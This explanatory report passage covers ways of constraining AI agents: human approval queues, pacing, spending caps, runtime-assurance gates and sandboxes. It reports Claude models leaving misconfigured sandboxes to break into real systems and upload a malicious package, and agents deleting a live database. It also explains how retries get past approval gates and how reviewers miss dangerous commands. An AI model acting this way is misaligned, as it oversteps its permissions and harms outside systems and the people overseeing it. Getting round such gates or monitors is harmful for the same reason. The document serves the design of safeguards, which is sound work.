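| Time per approval | Approvals per person per day | Reviewers for all 480,000 actions | Reviewers for the 0.8% that are irreversible |
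|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 2,880 | 167 | 2 |
| 1 minute | 480 | 1,000 | 8 |
| 5 minutes | 96 | 5,000 | 40 |

The last column uses the share of tool calls that appeared irreversible in Anthropic's study of agent autonomy. Reviewing only those calls is practical if software can identify them correctly.

Reviewers also miss many dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did programming tasks with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and approved or refused its commands. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. At one minute per approval, a reviewer would reach 50 requests in less than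 an hour.

The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, so people protecting their own systems may do better. Anthropic was also promoting an automated alternative, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests, but most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully people review them.

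If reviewers caught 13.6% of the harmful actions in the example, they would stop about 260 of the 1,920. Cutting the agents' speed to a tenth would prevent 1,728. But a review queue can also limit speed. Ten reviewers could approve at most 4,800 actions a day, so even if they approved everything without reading it, the agents would take only about 19 harmful actions in four days.

Most companies faced with a queue that grows by 475,000 requests a day would press reviewers to go faster or let agents skip the queue. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. Some users turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and file systems and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Without it,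 these users would have had to answer hundreds of requests per session.

Reid and colleagues propose setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the company would have to slow the agents, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The agents would then wait for the reviewers, who wouldn't have to rush. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds ways to keep reviewers alert, such as rotating them between tasks and tracking whether they disagree with the agent less often as they tire.

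Companies can also require fewer approvals. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that letting Claude Code act freely inside a sandbox cut approval requests by 84%. The same cut would leave the 1,000 agents with 76,800 requests a day, which would take 160 reviewers at a minute per request. The sandbox has to be set up correctly, because nobody reviews what happens inside it.

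Another option is to approve an agent's plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of its individual requests. This suggests that they read plans more carefully, but it doesn't measure how many dangers they catch, because they may often reject a plan when they prefer another approach. A plan also gives them more to judge, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. But an agent may depart from an approved plan, so the risky steps still need a check.

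Software can do much of this checking. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so that those explanations can't influence its decisions. In tests, an earlier version wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and ask a person. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to infrastructure themselves.

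Slowing the agents down multiplies the benefit of such a check. If a classifier blocked 89% of the harmful actions in the example, about 211 of the 1,920 would get through. If the agents also ran at one-tenth speed, about 21 would.

### Slow harm and fast opponents

Pacing helps less when harm takes a long time to appear. If the company in the example needs 180 days to notice, its agents take 86,400 harmful actions at full speed and 8,640 at one-tenth speed. To keep the total at 192, it would have to slow them by a factor of 450, to about one action per agent per day. Few companies would run agents that slowly. Holding periods have the same weakness, because a pension recommendation may take years to prove wrong and a company can't delay it that long.

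In a contest, slowing down one side can help the other. A warship can't control the speed of an incoming missile. It may have less than half a minute to stop a supersonic one, so a rule that its defenses wait a minute before firing would let the missile hit before they fired.

Defenders against hackers face the same problem over minutes or hours. Suppose an intruder takes over six computers an hour, and the company's defensive agents may disconnect only two an hour. After five hours the intruder holds 20 computers. If the agents could disconnect ten an hour, they could keep up. A strict cap on Hugging Face's defensive agents could have given the July attackers more time.

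A company can still slow down some of its defenders' actions. Disconnecting a computer is easy to reverse, so an agent can do it immediately, while wiping the computer's disk can wait for a person. This works less well for a warship, which can't take back an interceptor after launch.

Defenders can also slow the attacker. If a login page accepts five guesses a minute for each account, an intruder needs about 139 days to try every six-digit code. The limit has to apply to the account rather than to each agent, because an intruder with 1,000 agents could otherwise make 5,000 guesses a minute and finish in under three and a half hours.

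### Who pays for going slowly?

Slowing agents tenfold also removes 90% of their useful work. Requiring manual approval probably reduces output less. Anthropic says that among business customers, users of its automatic mode submit about 25% more code changes. If the mode caused the whole difference, manual approval had been reducing their output by about a fifth. But the teams that adopted the mode may already have been more productive.

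Whether a cap is worth its cost depends on what the company already knows. Suppose the company knows that each action is worth $1 and that one action in a thousand is harmful. If a harmful action costs $500, the average action does 50 cents of harm, so the agents are worth running and a cap wastes money. If a harmful action costs $2,000, the average action has a net loss of $1, and the company should not run the agents at any speed.

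A cap makes most sense when the company doesn't yet know which case it is in. If both cases are equally likely, the company loses $480,000 on average over four days at full speed, and $48,000 at one-tenth speed. If it learns the true cost in that time, it can raise the speed or shut the agents down. Pacing is therefore most useful for new agents and new tasks, much like a staged release. It can also be worth keeping where agents copy one another's mistakes, because harm then grows faster than the number of actions.

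Competition makes it harder to slow agents down. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, it may lose business to agents without them. They suggest certifying safer agents so that customers will pay more for them, but concede that the costs and risks are often hard to estimate in advance. Reid and colleagues are more pessimistic about restraint where agents share a limited resource, because a company whose agents hold back leaves more for its competitors. Whoever runs the shared system therefore has to enforce the limit on everyone.

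IEX attracted traders to a slower exchange, which suggests that customers will choose a delay that protects them. A retailer could similarly advertise that its shopping agent waits an hour before making any purchase over $500. But customers have little reason to choose a restriction that mainly protects other people, such as a limit on how many messages their agents send to strangers. That kind of limit probably has to come from the mail service or the law.

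## Which limits on what an AI agent can do hold up?

Bounding restricts an agent before it starts work. Some bounds describe safe outcomes, as an airliner's flight envelope does. An equivalent for an agent is "never give a customer misleading advice." Enforcing it requires a way to measure misleading advice (condition 1) and agreement on where it begins (condition 2). Other bounds restrict means, such as the files an agent can open, the money it can spend, the sites it can contact and the hours it can work. A payment system can enforce a $500 limit without assessing whether any purchase is wise. Limits on means require control over every channel (condition 6), and they don't prevent harm that an agent can do while staying within them.

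### Knight Capital's missing limits

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, when its software spent 45 minutes trading shares that no customer had ordered.

Knight's router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Shortly before the accident, Knight installed new code that reused an old setting. The setting had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had abandoned in 2003 but never deleted. A technician did not copy the new code to one of the eight servers, so on that server the setting switched Power Peg back on. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, and the server kept sending orders for shares it had already traded.

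The router made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of those stocks and was about $3.15 billion short in the other 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own.

Two missing limits could have stopped the router early:

- Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with the orders entering it. A customer's order for 1,000 shares never requires trades in more than 1,000 shares.
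- Knight had no firm-wide cap on its positions that blocked new orders automatically. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to the router.

If the positions grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second, so the account passed its limit within the first second. A firm that handled a tenth of US stock trading would need a much higher overall limit, but even a cap of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million with that cap.

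Senior staff at Knight noticed the growing account when the market opened, so detection was not the main problem. Their monitoring tool could not block orders, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight's computers had also sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the opening, but nobody acted on them because Knight had not designed them as alerts.

Price-based safeguards were poorly suited to Knight's failure. Knight's own price limit blocked orders more than 9.5% away from the best price on the market. It did not apply to the 212 orders, because they had arrived before the opening, and it would not have stopped a flood of orders at ordinary prices. In 75 of the 154 stocks, Knight made up more than a fifth of the trading and contributed to price moves of over 5%, according to the SEC. In many of the others, a price trigger would have had little movement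 to detect. A market-wide circuit breaker would have been even less useful, since Knight was pushing some stocks up and others down, and a halt would have stopped trading nationwide because of one broker's server.

An SEC rule already required brokers to block orders that exceeded preset capital limits. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case under that rule (SEC, 2013).

A spending cap on an agent can fail if it counts only completed payments. Under a $10,000 cap, the agent could place ten orders for $3,000 each before the first payment goes through. Knight's limits for some trading groups had a similar flaw, because they ignored orders that were still waiting to trade. The cap should count money as soon as the agent commits it and, like a cap on speed, cover all of a company's agents together. Even then, it limits only what the company pays, so an agent with $50 could still buy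 an advertisement that libels a competitor.

### Limits on time, place and target

Air-defense commanders can give a weapon fewer chances to make a mistake even if they can't improve its decisions. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires autonomous weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area that commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from its operator.

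The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against fast or massed attacks, provided they target equipment, such as missiles, rather than people.

A limit on time works through simple arithmetic:

chances for a mistaken shot = harmless objects passing per hour × hours of permission

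If ten friendly aircraft pass an air-defense battery every hour, the battery has 240 chances to hit one if it may fire automatically all day, but only five if it may do so for half an hour. The time limit doesn't change how likely the weapon is to misjudge each aircraft. Whoever sets the limit has to know what tends to be in the area, but doesn't have to measure the weapon's error rate.

Limits on where and when a system can act transfer directly to AI agents. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's live database was doing a task in a test environment. Credentials that worked only in that environment would have prevented the deletion, whatever the agent was trying to do.

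*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes an agent that diagnoses faults in a safety-critical plant and may carry out only pre-approved actions. When the agent's checks fail or it is very uncertain, a supervising program restricts it further, for example to monitoring. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) is a framework for testing the advice that language models give to industrial plants. It adds a useful rule that an agent's authority may narrow during a task but can't expand just because the agent claims to need more, however persuasive the claim.

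### The Simplex design

Aviation can also enforce a limit on outcomes when nobody can verify the pilot or program in charge. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. The instructor radioed three times for the student to recover. During the third call, the jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the jet recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

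Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use this case to introduce runtime assurance, in which a simple, checked component watches a complex one and takes over before it leaves the envelope. One common form, the Simplex architecture, works like this:

1. A complex controller that nobody has fully verified, such as a person or a neural network, proposes an action.
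2. A monitor works out what state the action would lead to.
3. If a simple, verified fallback could still keep the system safe from that state, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the fallback takes over. In the F-16, the fallback is a single maneuver, a roll to wings level and a pull-up at five times the force of gravity.

Sha (2008), the computer scientist who devised Simplex, points out in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* that the monitor only has to check whether the system will remain recoverable after a command, not whether the command is correct. The Boeing 777, for example, has an advanced flight controller and a simpler one based on the 747's, which airlines had used for over 25 years. The advanced controller should keep the aircraft in conditions that the simpler one can handle.

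The switch has to come while recovery is still possible. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything, but no brake can save it. The braking distance is

speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

A car traveling at 100 miles per hour, or about 45 meters per second, needs about 125 meters to stop if it slows by 8 meters per second every second. If the brakes take half a second to engage, it needs another 22 meters. The monitor has to switch to the fallback, braking, while an obstacle is still about 147 meters away, when the driver may see no danger. The recoverable set is the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the car safe. Unless the fallback works instantly, this set is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet.

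Switching too early is also a problem. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off. To find the right moment to switch, engineers had pilots fly toward the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the engineers concluded from these tests that a recovery with less than 1.5 seconds to spare would not be a nuisance.

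### What would an agent fall back to?

Simplex transfers most easily to agents that control machines. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for robots, drones and vehicles, with a verified safe controller ready to take over. A delivery robot can often stop safely, and engineers can use physics to calculate how much room it needs.

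Some office tasks also have an obvious fallback. In Sha's example, a fast but unverified program sorts a list, and a second program checks that the list is in order and has lost no items. If the fast program is late or wrong, a slow, proven one does the sorting. An agent that schedules deliveries could work the same way if software can check that every parcel has a truck and no truck is overloaded.

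For less predictable tasks, the fallback could be to undo the agent's actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system called STRATUS that keeps a list of executed actions so that a separate undo agent can reverse them. The recoverable set is then every state that the undo agent can reverse.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) found it surprisingly hard to determine which agent actions can't be undone. They sorted 536 agent tools into five classes, from reading data, which changes nothing, to irreversible actions such as sending data to outsiders. About 62% of the tools fell into the first class and 21% into the last. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI help, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels exactly, and 67 were stricter. The two sets of ratings were based on different assumptions, for instance about whether an outsider might see a change before someone reversed it.

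Undoing an action can also cause harm. In experiments, restoring a saved file erased edits that someone else had made in the meantime. Merging the versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits needed a decision about what to keep. Deleting a table that an agent had created returned the database to exactly its earlier state, but could also delete an entry that a colleague had since added.

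An undo system can't reverse effects outside the company. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems for agents and finds that none removes the need to sort out effects already released to outside services. If an agent requests a payment and gets no reply, trying again may pay twice, and giving up may leave the payment unmade, so the agent first has to ask the bank whether the original request went through.

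Cordon, one of the systems in that comparison, holds outgoing effects in an outbox and checks them together before releasing any. An email in the outbox can still be cancelled, so the check happens at the last moment when it can help. This slows the agent somewhat, and it doesn't suit tasks where the agent needs a reply before it can continue.

A monitor can detect that a car is about to hit a wall because the car approaches it gradually. With an AI agent, there may be no such trend to watch, because the agent can go from writing a harmless draft to leaking a file in a single step. The monitor therefore has to check each action before it happens.

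*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that a system can check during operation that it has a safe fallback, and keep the last one that passed, so engineers don't always have to verify the fallback in advance. For an agent, this could mean allowing a change to a database only after a program has made a backup and confirmed that it restores correctly.

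### What the 2026 designs guarantee

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) put a filter between an agent and its tools. The filter reduces the agent's situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write files and whether it has confirmation for a change. For each combination of facts, the filter lists the permitted actions, which always include a halt that hands control to a person.

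SafetyDrift, the monitor described earlier, estimated risk from what agents usually do next. Baheri and Wei instead assume that the agent always picks the most dangerous permitted action:

worst risk with k steps left = the highest value, over all permitted actions, of the average worst risk with k − 1 steps left

The filter forbids actions until this risk falls below a chosen ceiling. Because the calculation assumes the worst possible agent, a company doesn't have to redo it when replacing the model. The probabilities come from ordinary logs, which don't have to contain any accidents, with a margin for the limited amount of data. The filter treats actions that never appear in the logs as maximally uncertain, so it blocks those that could lead to harm.

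The researchers ran a scripted agent and small language models behind the filter 1,050 times in a simulated file system. Some runs included hidden instructions meant to make the agent cause harm. Without the filter, the worst agent caused harm in 84.7% of its runs, and with it none did. The filter forbade only 4.2% of the possible combinations of situation and action. A cruder filter that blocked anything rare in the logs was also safe but forbade 80.2%.

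These results are promising, but the models were far weaker than current ones and the simulation had only six tools, including the halt. The guarantee assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant to what happens next. Logs can disprove this assumption but can't prove it. The guarantee also assumes that halting is always safe, which would be wrong for the agent that assigns hospital beds. The ceiling applies to each task, so with a ceiling of 1%, a million tasks could include 10,000 harmful ones.

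Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, identify a weakness in gates that judge one proposal at a time. Suppose a gate wrongly accepts 5% of dangerous actions, and an agent keeps proposing new ones after each refusal. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous action gets through is

1 − 0.95^k

where k is the number of proposals. That is 40% for ten proposals and 92% for fifty. The agent needn't be malicious, since retrying is normal behavior for agents.

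An agent can't get a dangerous action through the gate by retrying if the gate fixes its whole list of permitted actions before the agent proposes anything. A dangerous action then gets through only if it is on the list. Wan and colleagues prove that the total risk stays below a limit whichever model is behind the gate, provided that a verified fallback exists and the agent cannot bypass the gate.

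They also prove a limit on every such gate. If two situations look identical to the gate but require different decisions, then

(chance of allowing the dangerous action) + (chance of blocking the harmless one) ≥ 1

Suppose an agent can email either a clean summary or one with raw customer data. A gate that checks only which tools the agent used can't distinguish the two emails. If it lets 90% of the clean summaries through, it also lets through at least 90% of the leaks. A better gate has to check what the email contains.

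Reading messages means judging what people meant, and here the guarantees get weaker. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose three successive checks: whether a plan fits the user's intent and the rules, whether current conditions allow it, and whether the machine carries it out safely. If each check holds with a probability of 99%, all three hold with a probability of at least

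99% + 99% + 99% − 200% = 97%

Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the 99%, because standard statistical methods require independent samples and each step of an agent's work depends on earlier steps. The estimates also have to be redone whenever the model changes. Baheri and Wei avoid this only because their filter doesn't account for what the user intended.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) describes a guardrail that aims for certainty by rejecting any action whose result would break one of a fixed list of safety rules. The guardrail can rule out every state that the rules describe as bad, but it can't rule out harmful states that the rules omit.

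| Design | What it guarantees | What it leaves to probability or judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Baheri and Wei | A ceiling on irreversible harm per task, for any model | The remaining risk; whether the chosen facts are enough |
| Wan and colleagues | A ceiling that retries can't raise | What the gate can't see; whether the fallback works |
| Bensalem and colleagues | A minimum chance that all three checks hold | The probability for each check |
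| *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* | No action that breaks a listed rule | Whether the list is complete |

Yu and colleagues, whose design for stopping repetitive agents also borrows from Simplex, call the transfer to language models "non-trivial" because the failures come from faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware. In all of these designs, the firm guarantee covers only the gate and what it lets through, so how well it protects anyone depends on how people have defined harm.

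### Proofs about the software around an agent

Mathematical proof can settle some questions about that surrounding software. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false.

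Proving that software is correct used to take a great deal of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. If this becomes much easier, a company could demand proofs for the parts of its software that confine an agent, such as the program that checks spending limits. This would help prevent malfunctions in the safeguard itself, the problem behind the A320 recall.

A proof covers only the property it states. One of Anthropic's examples shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, provided they do one thing at a time and their inputs stay within a set size. A program that meets this standard can still pay the wrong person. Nobody has defined "harmless" as precisely for an agent's advice, so the advice can't yet be proved harmless.

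A proof about a program doesn't show that staff have installed it correctly or connected it to the right network. Knight Capital's new code worked properly on the seven servers that had it, but staff had failed to install it on the eighth.

### When the fence has a gap

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

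In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had behaved badly, because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they tried to hide what they were doing. Two protections failed together, because the network limit was missing and the models did not hold back when they saw signs that their surroundings were real. Telling the models that nothing was real probably made them less likely to hold back.

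A company can test its network limit before each run by having a small program inside the sandbox try to reach an outside address, and starting the run only if the attempt fails. A second block in separate network equipment helps if different people configure it. If each block has a gap in 1% of runs, and the gaps occur independently, both have a gap in only 0.01% of runs. But a mistake in a settings file that both blocks share would open both at once.

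Newer models seem to respect a weak sandbox much more often. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives results from a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. The figures show how often each model used credentials or files from outside it:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
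| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The fall from 39% to about 3% is a large improvement, but the gap between the last two models is probably too small to matter. The rates don't measure how often agents leave an intact sandbox. Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behavior outside tests harder to predict.

Even at 3.1% per task, a model's restraint is a poor substitute for a working barrier. If a company ran 100 independent tasks in a sandbox this weak, the chance that at least one agent would reach outside it would be about 96% at that rate, and for Mythos 5 it would be practically certain. A sandbox without a gap would hold both models equally well and would be just as reliable after the next model release.

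### Harm within the limits

An agent can do damage without exceeding any limit, most simply through actions that add up. With a limit of $500 per payment, an agent can make 100 payments of $499 and spend $49,900. A cap on the daily total fixes this, because money is easy to add. Risks involving information are harder to add up. For example, an agent may be allowed to read customer records and to visit websites, but using both permissions in one task creates a way for the records to leak.

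Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that, once an agent has read data, requires approval for any action that could send data out, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied it to recordings of earlier runs, 29 of which contained a successful attack that they could trace to a particular action. The rule would have required a person's approval for that action in all 29 runs. A simpler rule requiring approval for every change, but not for reading or web visits, would have done so in 18.

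Across 1,209 harmless runs, the stricter rule required 1,904 approvals, compared with 1,895 for the simpler one. But both rules required a person's approval about 1.6 times per run, and the recordings can't show whether the person would have refused. In the experiment with Claude Code described earlier, most people approved a clearly dangerous command.

A single permitted action can also do harm. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) describes an agent that has to free up disk space. It finds a folder of backups labeled "active", misunderstands the label and deletes the company's only usable restore points. The agent has permission to delete files there, and the command is valid. A narrower permission would prevent this deletion, but an agent whose job is to delete old backups needs permission to delete some backups.

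He and Yu propose that a panel of AI models with different roles, such as security auditor and database administrator, review each proposed change. In tests on 500 invented scenarios, the panel approved 0.3% of unsafe changes, compared with 18.5% for a single reviewer. These figures exclude ambiguous scenarios, which are probably the ones where a company most needs help. He and Yu, who work at the company developing the system, warn that models with similar training may make the same mistake. Limiting an agent's permissions was supposed to avoid uncertain judgments about outcomes, and the panel reintroduces them. The panel can still be worthwhile, because the permissions cap the damage when it is wrong.

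Limits on an agent's means are weakest against persuasion. An agent that can only talk, with no access to money or files, can still convince a customer to take out a loan that the customer can't repay. The customer, whom the company doesn't control, signs the contract, so the agent never exceeds its permissions. Similarly, Misra and colleagues note that a factory agent that may only give advice can identify a fault correctly and still recommend an unsafe repair, which an operator may then carry out.

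Agents can mislead one another in the same way. Bensalem and colleagues point out that messages from other agents can corrupt an agent's reasoning even when no single instruction looks malicious. Their three checks don't cover this, because they trace a plan back to one human user and don't certify what other agents say.

A company can still limit the consequences of what an agent says. It can restrict how many people the agent talks to and which subjects it discusses. For example, it can allow a sales agent to explain a loan's terms but not to recommend a loan. For large decisions, it can also require approval from someone who hasn't talked to the agent. A bank employee who sees only the customer's income and the size of the loan can check whether the customer can afford it, however convincing the agent was.
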